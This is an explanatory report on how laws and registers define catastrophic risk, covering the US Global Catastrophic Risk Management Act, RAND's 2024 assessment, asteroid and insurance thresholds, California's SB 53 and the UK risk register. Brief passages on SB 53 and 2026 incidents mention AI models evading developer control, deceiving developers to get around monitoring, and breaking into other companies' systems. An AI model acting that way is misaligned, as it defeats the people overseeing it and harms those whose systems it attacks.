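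Even with six good estimates, the total would mean little unless the experts used the same threshold. One might count a supervolcano as a global catastrophe if it caused one year of bad harvests, while another might count a nuclear war only if it killed a tenth of humanity. The Act doesn't define "significantly harm", so the authors have to agree on a meaning before they add up the estimates.

The report must also include a forecast of whether the risk will rise or fall significantly over the next ten years. Negotiators cut this period from thirty years. Ten years matches the gap between reports and is easier to forecast. It works well enough for asteroids, since the odds of an impact barely change from one decade to the next, but less well for new technologies, where the main worry may be what people will be able to build in twenty years.

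Congress also asked for proposals and legislative recommendations, but only on how to assess the risk better. Although the Act's title includes the word "management", the report does not have to recommend any way of making a catastrophe less likely. It may do so under a clause that allows other matters its writers consider appropriate.

### The basic-needs strategy

The Act's other main requirement is an annex on catastrophic incidents in each Federal Interagency Operational Plan, which sets out how federal agencies work together in a disaster. Each annex must contain a strategy for meeting basic needs. It must cover public alerts when a threat is high, ways to increase domestic supplies of essential goods, and work with states, tribes, businesses and charities. It must also promote "non-reliance on government relief", which in practice means asking households to prepare to look after themselves.

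The U.S. Code requires the people who write this strategy to assume that several levels of critical infrastructure have failed or no longer exist, and that state and local governments are equally affected or largely unable to function. They must also assume that the armed forces can give little help because they are fighting elsewhere or the catastrophe has disabled them. The usual "pull" system would then be useless because there might be no governor's office to request help.

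These assumptions describe something close to a national collapse, although the definition of a catastrophic incident requires only severe effects in one area. This is probably sensible for planning, because a strategy that works without state governments or the army should also work for a single ruined city, where both are still available. Earlier versions of the Act listed finance among the sectors that might fail and the chair of the Federal Reserve among the officials to consult. The final text omits both, so planners do not have to consider how people would buy food if the banks stopped working.

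Once the annex is in place, the head of FEMA has a year to lead an exercise that tests the strategy. The Secretary then has another year to report to Congress on the exercise and the work on the strategy. The Secretary must also recommend ways to improve readiness and any new powers that agencies need. But Congress set no deadline for finishing the annex, so the exercise has no fixed deadline either.

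## How the first US federal assessment applied the definition

Staff of the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA commissioned the first assessment from the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center, a research centre that RAND runs for the department. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covered six hazards: supervolcanoes, asteroids and comets, pandemics, climate change, nuclear war and artificial intelligence. It came out at the end of October 2024, about ten months after the Act's deadline for the first report to Congress.

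The assessment summarises existing research on each hazard, found through keyword searches of databases such as Scopus and Web of Science, and includes no new models. It uses only unclassified work. This matters little for volcanoes, but it leaves out whatever intelligence agencies know about the people who might start a nuclear war or release an engineered virus. According to a disclaimer, the results do not necessarily reflect the department's opinion or policy, so the report is better read as advice to the officials who answer to Congress than as the government's own view.

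The Act required an estimate of the cumulative risk over thirty years. The assessment omits this from its list of tasks taken from the Act, and its summary gives only a direction: global catastrophic risk has been rising and will probably keep rising over the next decade.

### What counts as a setback to civilization

Congress did not say how much harm would "set back human civilization", so the assessment interprets the phrase in terms of civilization collapse. It defines collapse as a fairly rapid breakdown of social and political order, generally with mass death, economic decline and the disintegration of governments. A collapse could also lead to extinction later, for example if the survivors could no longer deflect an asteroid.

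They also used the Act's definition of a "catastrophic incident" to explain what a global setback involves. This reading is doubtful, because that definition covers severe effects "in an area" and belongs to the part of the Act about feeding and sheltering Americans. But they mostly took from it a list of kinds of harm, so the mistake probably had little effect.

Willis and colleagues assessed each hazard under four headings:

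- **Mortality:** the number of deaths, to the nearest order of magnitude.
- **Ecosystem instability:** damage to the natural systems that people depend on.
- **Societal instability:** disruption of economies and governments.
- **Reduced human capability:** loss of health, social ties or control over one's surroundings, an idea they took from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum.

The assessment considered harms other than deaths because a disaster could kill relatively few people and still bring organised society to a halt. It sorted deaths into four bands, from "millions or fewer" to "billions or more", and described the other harms by their severity, geographical spread and duration. But it set no rule for which combination amounts to a global catastrophe, so two analysts could give an event the same ratings and still disagree about whether it qualifies.

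The assessment used the common threshold of 10 million deaths as one of several measures. It noted that cancer kills about that many people every year, and cardiovascular disease more than twice as many, without causing civilization to collapse. It inferred that the threshold must be meant for new events that might cause a collapse.

The assessment also included slow harms, such as the gradual spread of AI through critical infrastructure until society depends on systems that fail it. This fits poorly with the definition of collapse as "relatively rapid", but it is still a sensible choice, since a collapse that takes fifty years is still a collapse. It also avoids a gap in the UK's register, which gives chronic risks no impact score.

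The Act's definition of existential risk was easier to apply, but even extinction has more than one meaning. Some definitions require the human population to reach zero, while others count a fall below 5,000 people, presumably because so few might not recover. The authors did not choose between them.

### Six hazards and a solar storm

The assessment narrowed the Act's sixth example, emerging technologies, to AI and synthetic biology (the engineering of living things). It covered synthetic biology in the chapter on pandemics and AI in its own chapter.

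They also wrote that the Act had "narrowly identified" these six hazards. This is stricter than the statute, which offers them only as examples.

This reading leaves out severe solar storms, which could damage electricity grids across a wide area. Willis and colleagues discuss one only to illustrate the different ways of managing a risk. Engineers could shield equipment or have the grid switch off automatically when a warning came. Utilities could stockpile high-voltage transformers, which take a long time to make, and governments could store food. The assessment doesn't estimate how likely such a storm is or how many people it might kill, so readers can't judge from it whether these preparations are worth the money.

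### What the authors found

The table gives the main findings from Willis and colleagues. For asteroids, it shows only the size that would cause global devastation.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Possible harm | Evidence | Risk over the next decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet | An object about 3 km wide hits roughly every 10 million years | Global destruction, possibly extinction | Craters, telescope surveys | Steady or falling |
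| Supervolcano | About 6.7 in 100,000 a year | Hundreds of millions to billions of deaths | Better on frequency than on global effects | Steady |
| Climate change | Under 1% for warming above 4°C | Deaths, damaged ecosystems, slower growth | Good for near-term temperatures, weaker for later decades | Rising |
| Nuclear war | From negligible to over 80% this century | Hundreds of millions of direct deaths, billions of indirect ones, possibly extinction | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones | Rising |
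| Pandemic | No figure | Mass illness and death, social disruption | Strong for natural outbreaks, weak for accidents and attacks | Rising |
| AI | No figure | Makes other risks worse, could disempower humanity | Very little | Apparently rising, by an unknown amount |

Smaller asteroids hit far more often. One about 30 metres across, big enough to devastate a city, hits roughly once a century, and one about 300 metres across, which could devastate a country, hits roughly once every 100,000 years. Neither would normally be a global catastrophe. The assessment cites a scenario in which an asteroid about 700 metres wide strikes north-west Africa and causes millions of immediate casualties. According to the assessment, only objects of about a kilometre or more could directly cause catastrophic economic disruption.

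Over the Act's thirty-year horizon, these return periods imply about a 26% chance of at least one city-destroying impact somewhere on Earth, though most of the planet is ocean or sparsely populated. For a 3-kilometre object, the chance is about 3 in a million. That figure is probably too high for the next thirty years, because it is based on an average over geological time, and astronomers have already found most of the very large asteroids that could hit the Earth. None of those is a danger for at least a century. Comets are harder to spot, but they make up less than 1% of the total impact risk.

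The same calculation, with a return period of 15,000 years, gives a supereruption a chance of about 0.2% in thirty years. Older estimates of the return period ran as high as 714,000 years. The period is hard to estimate mainly because erosion and burial destroy old volcanic deposits, so a simple count misses many eruptions. Later researchers corrected for the missing deposits and got 17,000 years. Another team looked for layers of volcanic sulphur in ice from both Greenland and Antarctica and got 14,300. These two quite different methods roughly agree, which is good reason to trust a figure near 15,000.

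The death toll from a supereruption is much less certain. Most of the deaths would come from hunger, after sulphur in the upper atmosphere cooled the planet and ruined harvests. The assessment gives a range of hundreds of millions to billions, but with low confidence, because little rigorous research supports it and some of the available figures come from news sites quoting a scientist. Supereruptions therefore have one of the best likelihood estimates on the list but a very poor estimate of harm, which the statutory definition depends on.

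The likelihood of nuclear war is hard to judge. Estimates range from negligible to over 80%, which mainly shows that forecasters disagree. The top figure covers a hundred years, while the Act's horizon is thirty. If the danger were constant, an 80% chance over a hundred years would be about 38% over thirty. The estimates also cover any nuclear war, including a small one that might not set back civilization worldwide.

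The 2024 assessment called the likelihood of an AI catastrophe "deeply uncertain" and found little data or rigorous modelling on which to base an estimate. By September 2026, a growing number of experts believed that superintelligence was possible, according to RAND's *The Center on AI, Security, and Technology*.

### Why there is no ranking by probability

Risk analysts often rank hazards by multiplying each event's probability by its consequences. Willis and colleagues declined to do this for two reasons.

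The assessment described the evidence as too thin. AI has no track record, supereruptions are rare and the known ones happened long ago, and scientists do not fully understand how extreme climate change would unfold. Analysts sometimes fill such gaps by asking experts for their best guesses in a structured way, but according to the assessment, the answers would probably warrant little confidence for very new or poorly understood risks.

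Their other reason was that the six hazards come from very different processes. They argued that a single list of probabilities would hide more than it revealed. For each hazard, they instead asked how it might unfold, what harm it could do, what people could do about it and how good the evidence is. This approach shows where in a chain of events knowledge is lacking and where someone could intervene. They also plotted the hazards by the geographical extent of the harm and the quality of the evidence.

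Thin evidence is a convincing reason not to give probabilities for AI and engineered pandemics. Once a guess of 2% or 20% appeared in a government report, people would cite it as an established figure. The reason is weaker for asteroids and volcanoes, for which the assessment does give figures.

The different processes behind these risks are not a very persuasive reason to avoid comparing them. House fires and burglaries also have different causes, and insurers routinely compare them. An official with a fixed budget has to decide whether to spend the next million dollars on telescopes or vaccines, and a chart of evidence quality isn't enough to make that decision. Rough ranges, with a clear warning about the weakest ones, would have helped more.

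The assessment's use of "epistemic uncertainty" could also mislead readers. It applies the term to things that nobody can know, such as the true probability of nuclear war, whereas statisticians normally use it for ignorance that more research could reduce.

### The dispute over climate change

Roger Pielke, who had treated the Act's examples as a fixed agenda, thought the report was well done. He particularly welcomed its treatment of climate change. The report did not identify climate change as an existential risk, and said that any one mechanism of climate harm, though potentially devastating in a region, "might not rise to the level of a global catastrophe". It also said that activists who call climate change existential are not necessarily relying on an objective assessment of the risk.

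Pielke is right that the report does not support the claim that climate change is likely to cause human extinction. But he goes further than the report when he describes the risks as local and regional rather than global. The report's sentence is about single mechanisms, and droughts, floods and crop failures can happen together. The report also states that warming above 4°C could have catastrophic outcomes. Its figure of under 1% is an upper limit, so the chance could be far smaller or close to the roughly 0.7% chance of a supereruption in the next century.

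The result depends heavily on the threshold. In a passage that Pielke quotes, the assessment tests climate change against the loss of 25% of the world's population, or 2 billion people. It found that no published study suggests a single event on that scale, and that even a century of accumulated deaths would fall short. The assessment acknowledges that this threshold is very high. It is 200 times the 10 million deaths used elsewhere in the assessment, a total that 100,000 deaths a year would reach within a century. The threshold also counts only deaths, although under the assessment's own framework deaths alone cannot determine what is a catastrophe.

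Pielke also wanted the assessment to cover more hazards and to be repeated every year or two instead of every ten. He has a good case on timing, at least for AI, because the next report is not due until 2033. He also noted that the assessment does not mention that the president and several agencies had called climate change an existential threat. A footnote does mention that the defense secretary had.

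Willis and colleagues discuss a broader objection to this kind of work. Critics such as the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini argue that talk of hypothetical AI catastrophes takes money and attention away from people whom AI systems already harm. Willis and colleagues reply that governments can look for measures that help with both present and future dangers, such as making communities healthier and more resilient. Hospitals and food reserves can do both, but a mission to deflect an asteroid is useful only when an asteroid is heading for Earth.

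### The strategy and the exercise

The assessment describes its analysis as a foundation for the Act's other requirements, which suggests that the basic-needs strategy had not yet been written in 2024. It is unclear whether officials have written it since, and neither the strategy nor the exercise to test it has a fixed deadline.

There is no clear sign of the exercise either. The Congressional Research Service's *National Level Exercises* (2026), a briefing updated in July, describes the large exercises that FEMA runs every two years and the laws behind them, but does not mention the Act. The 2024 exercise simulated a hurricane in Hawaii and cyberattacks in Guam that worsened the supply problems. The 2026 exercise, which began in April and will end in 2027, is about terrorist-backed cyberattacks that damage critical infrastructure.

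That scenario is closer to what Congress had in mind, but it is still a poor match. Its stated objectives concern cybersecurity, coordination and public messaging, not feeding and sheltering people for months. Colorado's state government is also taking part, whereas the Act requires planners to assume that state governments can barely function. FEMA could not easily choose a different scenario by itself, because the priorities of senior officials on the National Security Council often guide the choice. FEMA also does not publish the results of these exercises, so the public might never learn how such a test went.

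The future of FEMA, which would lead this work, is also uncertain. Bills in Congress range from making it an independent, cabinet-level agency to abolishing it and giving states block grants, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* (2026). MeriTalk reported that in 2025 President Trump ordered a new National Resilience Strategy and a shift of responsibility for disaster preparedness from FEMA to state and local governments. A strategy built on that shift would depend on the same governments that the Act directs planners to count as lost.

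## Laws that set the threshold as a number

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act leaves others to decide how much harm is "significant", but some laws set the threshold as a number. Congress told NASA to look for asteroids at least 140 metres across. In California, a risk from AI can count as catastrophic if more than 50 people could die or be seriously injured.

The main advantage of a numerical threshold is certainty. A company can check in advance whether a law applies to it, and anyone can check whether an agency has met its target. The disadvantage is that cases just above and just below the number are treated very differently even though they are nearly identical. The number also stays in force after the reasons for it have changed, unless legislators amend it.

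### How NASA got from one kilometre to 140 metres

In 1998, under pressure from Congress, NASA undertook to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids larger than one kilometre within ten years. The House Committee on Science's *George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act* (2005) summarises a 2002 hearing at which David Morrison, a NASA scientist, explained the choice of size. An object of about a kilometre would throw enough dust into the stratosphere to disturb the climate worldwide. The threshold therefore roughly marked the size at which an impact would harm people all over the world, wherever it struck.

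By the time of the hearing, astronomers had found more than 600 of an estimated 1,000 such asteroids, and witnesses disagreed about what to do next. Morrison wanted to look for objects that could kill millions of people, and thought those 200 to 300 metres across posed the greatest tsunami danger. Edward Weiler, NASA's head of space science, called a full search for smaller objects premature and said NASA should not take part if astronomers ran it from the ground.

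The committee sided with Morrison, and its 2005 bill set the minimum at 100 metres. The committee said that smaller objects seemed to pose a credible threat, but did not explain why it chose 100. The law Congress passed that December set the minimum at 140 metres instead. This matches the recommendation of a NASA study team, which in 2003 compared the cost of various searches with the damage they might prevent. The team wanted to remove 90% of the remaining risk from asteroids smaller than a kilometre, and calculated that cataloguing 90% of the hazardous objects larger than 140 metres would achieve this.

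The U.S. Code's *Title 51—National and Commercial Space Programs* requires NASA to detect and track near-Earth objects "equal to or greater than 140 meters in diameter". The goal was to catalogue 90% of them within 15 years, by 30 December 2020.

A limit in metres is less exact than it looks, because most telescopes measure an asteroid's brightness and not its width. Astronomers estimate the diameter D, in kilometres, from the absolute magnitude H (a standard measure of brightness) and the share of sunlight p that the surface reflects:

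D = (1329 / √p) × 10^(−H/5)

In practice, astronomers count objects with an H of 22 or brighter. An asteroid with an H of 22 is about 140 metres wide if its surface reflects 14% of sunlight. At the same brightness, a dark asteroid that reflects 5% would be about 240 metres wide, and a pale one that reflects 25% would be about 105 metres. The count therefore includes some asteroids that are too small and misses some dark ones that are large enough.

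### What the target achieved

NASA reached the one-kilometre goal in about 2011, roughly three years late, and has now found more than 95% of those asteroids. By 2025, astronomers had found only about 11,000 of an estimated 25,000 objects at least 140 metres across, or 44%.

A lack of money was a large part of the problem. Neither Congress nor the administration provided new funds for the search, according to Universe Today's *NASA Doesn't Receive Enough Money for Mandated Asteroid Search*. The House bill had proposed just $20 million a year for two years.

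The figure still guided later work. In 2008, Congress told NASA to ask for proposals for a medium-sized space mission to find objects of at least 140 metres. In 2022, it found that NASA had not met the 2020 goal, a finding recorded in the U.S. Code, and ordered yearly progress reports until the catalogue is 90% complete. The reports must also cover NEO Surveyor, the infrared space telescope that NASA is building for the search. The numerical target made the failure clear, which would have been much harder to establish if Congress had asked NASA to find "most of the dangerous asteroids".

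The percentage of asteroids found depends on an estimate of how many are still undiscovered, because the law defines completion in terms of "statistically predicted populations". If there were 20,000 objects instead of 25,000, NASA would already have found 55% of them.

The target also excludes smaller objects. The asteroid that exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia in 2013 was only about 20 metres wide, but it injured more than 1,000 people, mostly through broken glass. In 2017, Congress asked NASA to assess what it would need to track objects below 140 metres, but did not change the target. The target does not cover long-period comets either. Brian Marsden, who then ran the international clearing house for asteroid observations, told the 2002 hearing that they might be more dangerous than asteroids because they are less predictable. A catalogue of nearby orbits is little help against a comet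 arriving from the outer solar system for the first time in thousands of years.

### The 1% rule for warnings

The International Asteroid Warning Network, a group of observatories and space agencies set up on the UN's recommendation, warns governments when an asteroid more than about 10 metres wide has more than a 1% chance of hitting the Earth. A companion group of space agencies starts to consider deflection missions at the same probability, if the asteroid is more than about 50 metres wide and might hit within 50 years. The network recommends preparations on the ground only if the chance of impact is above 10% and the asteroid is more than about 20 metres wide and might hit within 20 years.

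The network issued its first warning under this rule in January 2025, for 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres wide. The estimated chance of an impact in 2032 rose to 3.1% in February and then fell almost to zero within a week.

This rise and fall is normal. Early observations leave a long corridor of places where the asteroid might be on the day it passes. Suppose the Earth takes up 1% of that corridor. If new observations cut the corridor in half and the Earth is still inside it, the chance of impact doubles to 2%, though the asteroid's path hasn't changed. More observations usually show that the Earth is outside the corridor, and the chance drops to zero. If the estimates are sound, about 99 out of 100 asteroids with a 1% chance of impact will miss, so the rule should produce a long run of false alarms.

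The rule uses the same 1% threshold for asteroids of every size, for no obvious reason. A 2% chance of impact by a 10-metre asteroid requires a warning, but a 0.9% chance of impact by a one-kilometre asteroid does not, even though the larger one has about a million times the mass at the same density. The harm is probably small, because NASA and the European Space Agency publish impact probabilities far below 1% online, and astronomers would speak up about the larger asteroid anyway.

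*A system under stress*, by Mineur, Möller-Loswick and Olin-Pape of the Global Challenges Foundation, contrasts the 1% rule with the lack of a similar rule for the collapse of the AMOC, the Atlantic current system that carries heat north. They think the risk of collapse is far higher than 1%. They are right that no such rule exists, but they exaggerate when they write that the world mobilises a coordinated response at 1%. A 1% risk triggers only a notice and some planning. A similar rule for the AMOC would be harder to apply, because scientists can calculate an asteroid's orbit much more precisely than the odds of a current collapsing.

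### Terrorism insurance and nuclear accidents

The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 sets dollar thresholds for the federal government to share insurers' losses. The Treasury secretary must first certify an attack as an "act of terrorism", which requires total property and casualty insurance losses of more than $5 million. The government then pays only if the whole industry's insured losses from certified attacks exceed $200 million in a year. If they do, each insurer pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the relevant kinds of insurance, and the government pays 80% of the rest. The programme stops paying once total losses reach $100 billion. Congress last renewed the programme in 2019, until the end of 2027.

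The $200 million trigger has a very sharp edge. Take an insurer with $50 million of relevant premiums, and so a $10 million deductible, that happens to cover everything an attack destroys. If the losses are $199 million, the insurer pays all of it. If they are $201 million, the government pays 80% of the $191 million above the deductible, and the insurer's share falls to about $48 million. The extra $2 million of damage saves the insurer about $151 million. (The Treasury may later recover some of its money through a surcharge on policyholders.)

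A threshold in insured losses can also exclude attacks that mainly hurt people. The Boston Marathon bombing of 2013 killed three people and injured more than 260, but the Treasury never certified it. Inflation keeps lowering the threshold's real value, since $5 million in 2002 was worth about $9 million in 2025 prices.

The Price-Anderson Act sets no numerical threshold for an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". The Act, which Congress extended in 2024 until the end of 2065, limits the nuclear industry's liability for accidents and sets up a system to compensate victims. If an accident qualifies as an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, the company gives up defences such as having taken reasonable care, which makes it easier for victims to win in court. For an accident to qualify, the regulator must decide that the release of radiation beyond the site was "substantial" and that it has caused,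 or will probably cause, "substantial damages to persons offsite or property offsite". No court can review the decision.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission put the figures in its own rules. One test measures the size of the release, such as a dose of more than 20 rem to someone's whole body, several times what an American nuclear worker may receive in a year. An accident can meet a separate test, for damage, if five people outside the site die or go to hospital within 30 days with signs of injury, or if damage there totals $5 million. It can also meet this test if any one person suffers $2.5 million in damage, or if at least 50 people suffer $5,000 each and the total reaches $1 million.

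An accident must meet both tests to count as an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. The commission decided that the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, the worst accident in the history of American commercial nuclear power, did not qualify because the release was too small. Insurers still paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. Letting a regulator set the figures makes them easier to update, but it gives an agency responsible for nuclear safety the final say on whether an accident was extraordinary.

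### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers of "frontier models", AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. A "catastrophic risk" is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on such a model will materially contribute to either of two results:

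- the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property

The harm must come from "a single incident" in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

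An earlier version of the bill, described by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, set the casualty threshold at more than 100 people. By September legislators had lowered it to 50. This widened the bill, although the committee's *SB 53* (2025) lists many ways in which they had narrowed it to satisfy opponents. The same analysis summarises the threshold as "more than 50 deaths", which leaves out serious injuries. This omission matters because an incident that seriously injured 51 people and killed nobody would qualify.

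The figures provide less certainty for AI than they do for asteroids or insurance. An insurer can add up its claims after an attack, but an AI developer has to judge beforehand whether its model might contribute to 51 casualties, and the law does not specify how probable that must be. The "single incident" requirement also excludes harm that builds up gradually. If a model helped criminals steal $10 million from each of 200 companies in unrelated attacks, the total would be $2 billion, but no single attack would come close to the threshold.

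Large developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their assessments when they release a model. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. This term has its own, mostly lower thresholds. One injured person is enough if a developer loses control of a model or someone steals its weights, the numbers that determine how it works. If nobody is hurt, an incident has to cause more than $1 billion of damage to count, unless a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

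Breaches in 2026 exposed this gap. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 had not covered a hack involving OpenAI, and that Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the law, called this a mistake. The Institute for Law & AI examined a breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and found it far from clear that any state law required a report. The state's emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. That is reasonable for ordinary hacks, but a model breaking into another company's systems without hurting anyone is the kind of early warning regulators would want.

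Starting in January 2027, New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026, will apply the same 50-person and $1 billion thresholds but give developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

California's law, SB 53, may change soon. Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules after the 2026 incidents, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), but his order cannot change the law's definitions. Stan reported in September that a Senate draft would override state AI laws (*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). SB 53 requires a yearly review of some of its definitions, including the computing threshold for a frontier model. The definition of catastrophic risk is not among them, so its thresholds of 50 people and $1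 billion will stay until legislators change them.

### How far apart the figures are

The table compares these thresholds with two that scholars use. Only SB 53 and the RAISE Act use the word "catastrophic" with their figures, but each law's figures separate the worst events from ordinary ones.

| Threshold | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Extraordinary nuclear occurrence (damage test) | 5 dead or in hospital | $5 million |
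| Certified act of terrorism | None | Over $5 million, insured |
| Federal payment for terrorism losses | None | Over $200 million, insured |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Over 50 dead or seriously injured | Over $1 billion |
| Common scholarly threshold for global catastrophe | 10 million dead | $10 trillion |
| Loss of a quarter of humanity | About 2 billion dead | None |

The common scholarly threshold is two million times the one in the nuclear rules, or a little over six orders of magnitude higher, for both people and money. If the upper end is instead the loss of a quarter of humanity, the range for people is more than eight orders of magnitude. Even the thresholds in the two AI laws are about five orders of magnitude below the scholars' 10 million deaths.

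Much of this range makes sense given what each law does. The nuclear threshold helps injured people win compensation, and it would be cruel to make them wait for a thousand others to fall ill. SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish documents and report incidents, so a low threshold adds fairly little to their burden. But comparing the labels without the figures is misleading. An AI accident that seriously injured 51 people could result from a "catastrophic risk" under SB 53, but it would fall far short of a "global catastrophic risk" under the 2022 federal Act.

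## How national risk registers score impact

A risk register compares dozens of very different events, so it needs a scale, whereas a numerical threshold in a law only determines whether an event qualifies. The UK register, which the government last updated on 14 July 2026, scores the impact of droughts, dam collapses and terrorist attacks on the same scale, from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic).

### Seven kinds of harm

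The department responsible for a risk first describes a reasonable worst-case scenario, meaning the worst plausible version of the event. It then estimates the harm on seven dimensions, which the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) sets out:

- **Human welfare:** deaths, injuries, illness (including mental illness), and people who need evacuation or shelter.
- **Behaviour:** changes in how people act, and public outrage.
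- **Essential services:** disruption to services such as healthcare, schools, food, water, energy, transport and banking.
- **Economy:** financial damage, including lost working hours.
- **Environment:** damage to the natural world.
- **Security:** effects on the police, armed forces, borders and criminal justice.
- **International order:** damage to the UK's foreign relations and influence, breaches of international law, and displacement of people abroad.

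Each dimension gets a score from 0 to 5, based on how widely the harm spreads, how severe it is and how long it lasts. Outside experts and other officials then challenge the scores, partly to catch departments that score similar harms differently.

The human welfare dimension counts only deaths "directly attributable" to the event. In a blackout, that would presumably include a patient whose ventilator stopped at home, but it might not include someone who died a year later because the hospital had cancelled a cancer scan. Assessors can still record the cancelled scan as disruption to healthcare, and they gave such harm more attention after COVID-19. According to the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2023), they added a measure of the state's ability to deliver services and updated the existing measure for education and children's services.

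### The bands for deaths, casualties and cost

The 2023 and 2025 editions give the same example bands for three measures:

| Score | Deaths | Casualties | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (minor) | 1–8 | 1–18 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 (limited) | 9–40 | 17–80 | Tens of millions |
| 3 (moderate) | 41–200 | 81–400 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 (significant) | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | Billions |
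| 5 (catastrophic) | Over 1,000 | Over 2,000 | Tens of billions |

The casualty bands overlap slightly, probably by mistake. The impact bands seem unchanged in the 2026 edition. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes a "moderate" risk in that edition as one with up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and a cost in the hundreds of millions.

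The scale is logarithmic, so each step up multiplies the harm instead of adding a fixed amount. The upper limit for deaths rises fivefold with each score, from 8 to 40 to 200 to 1,000, and the cost rises tenfold. This lets the scale distinguish between smaller events even though the register's pandemic scenario has up to 840,000 deaths. Five equal steps over that range would each cover 168,000 deaths, and almost every other event in the register would score 1.

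Because the bands for deaths and financial damage use different multipliers, the ratio of damage to deaths rises with the score, from roughly £1 million per death at a score of 1 to between £5 million and £10 million at a score of 4. If assessors weight deaths and money equally, a large disaster therefore needs far more financial damage per death than a small one to earn the same score for both. The register does not give the weights, so it is hard to tell whether this affects any final score.

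### From seven scores to one

In the 2023 and 2025 editions, assessors "combined" the seven scores into one overall score, but neither edition gives the formula. The UK Government guide to the 2026 edition instead describes the impact score as "driven by the most severe consequences" across the seven dimensions.

An event's overall impact rating could depend heavily on how assessors combine its scores. Suppose an event scores 5 for essential services, 4 for human welfare, 3 for the economy, 1 for behaviour, 1 for security and 0 for the other two dimensions. An assessor who averaged the scores would get 2 and call the event "limited", while one who used the highest score would call it "catastrophic". Averaging tends to rank events that do many kinds of harm above events that do severe harm of one kind, and using the highest score tends to do the reverse.

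Officials may have changed the method in 2026, or the guide may just explain the old method more clearly. If the method changed, some risks could have moved up the scale without becoming more dangerous.

The most striking change is in the score for loss of drinking water, which rose from 1, the lowest possible, in both 2023 and 2025 to 5 in 2026. In cost terms, a 1 means millions of pounds and a 5 means tens of billions. Officials cite new analysis, but a more severe scenario may also explain part of the rise. The 2025 edition described a failure in one region, where water companies would have to provide another supply within 24 hours. The 2026 guide discusses outages that last for weeks or months, affect hundreds of thousands of customers and might lead to evacuations.

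The 2026 register's score of 3 for a cyberattack on water infrastructure is also puzzling. Infosecurity Magazine describes a major disruption for a large population, with deaths and a recovery that could take several months. That sounds similar to the accidental failure, which scores 5. There may be a good reason for the difference, such as a smaller area or a shorter outage, but readers would need the seven separate scores to find it.

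Officials also average the scores of some sensitive risks before they plot them. The Cabinet Office says it groups these risks to avoid revealing secret or commercial information. In the 2023 register, cyberattacks on infrastructure had a combined impact score of 3. The Record reported that the worst case for a cyberattack on the gas network was a significant loss of supply throughout the country, with deaths from lack of heating. An average can hide such a case. Three attacks with scores of 5, 2 and 2 average 3, even though the first is catastrophic.

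Each risk's page in the register indicates the uncertainty with lines that extend from the plotted score. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the impact of a digital outage in the 2026 edition ranges from moderate to catastrophic, which could mean anything from 41 to more than 1,000 deaths.

### What the top score hides

The highest band for deaths starts just above 1,000 and has no upper limit, so deaths beyond that point cannot raise an event's score.

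Scenarios with very different death tolls can get similar impact scores, as two diseases in the 2025 register show. In the first scenario, health officials contain an outbreak of a new infectious disease. It has up to 2,000 cases and kills up to a quarter of those infected, or 500 people, and its impact score is 4. In the second, an uncontrolled pandemic makes half of a population of about 67 million ill and kills 2.5% of those people, or up to 840,000. Its impact score is 5, only one point higher, although the upper estimate of deaths is 1,680 times as large. Any outbreak that killed more than 1,000 people would get the same score for deaths as the pandemic.

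If the bands kept growing fivefold, the upper limit would be 5,000 deaths for a score of 5, 25,000 for a 6, 125,000 for a 7 and 625,000 for an 8. The pandemic would score 9 because its death toll is above that last limit.

The score for economic cost is also capped. An event can reach the top band by costing tens of billions of pounds, while COVID-19 cost the UK government hundreds of billions.

Six risks have the top impact score in the 2026 edition. Two of them, a pandemic and the loss of drinking water, also share a likelihood band of 5–25%, which puts them in the same cell of the matrix. BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), a post from a professional body for business continuity planners, therefore names them together as the most severe risks facing the UK.

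That is a fair reading of the matrix, but a poor measure of how much harm a water failure or a pandemic would do. The guide does not estimate how many people would die in a water failure. A long one could plausibly kill more than a thousand people, particularly if hospitals had to close. It is very hard to see how it could kill hundreds of thousands, because the government could bring in tankers and bottled water or move people to places where the taps still worked. In a pandemic, there may be nowhere safe to move people.

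### Whether the scale needs a sixth band

Emergency planners can fairly reply to this complaint that they prepare for "common consequences" rather than planning from the score. These are problems that many emergencies share, such as mass casualties, contaminated land and the loss of essential services. For example, a generator keeps a hospital open whether a storm or sabotage has cut the power. The government therefore builds general capabilities, such as stockpiles and specialist response teams, that it can use in many emergencies, including ones nobody has predicted.

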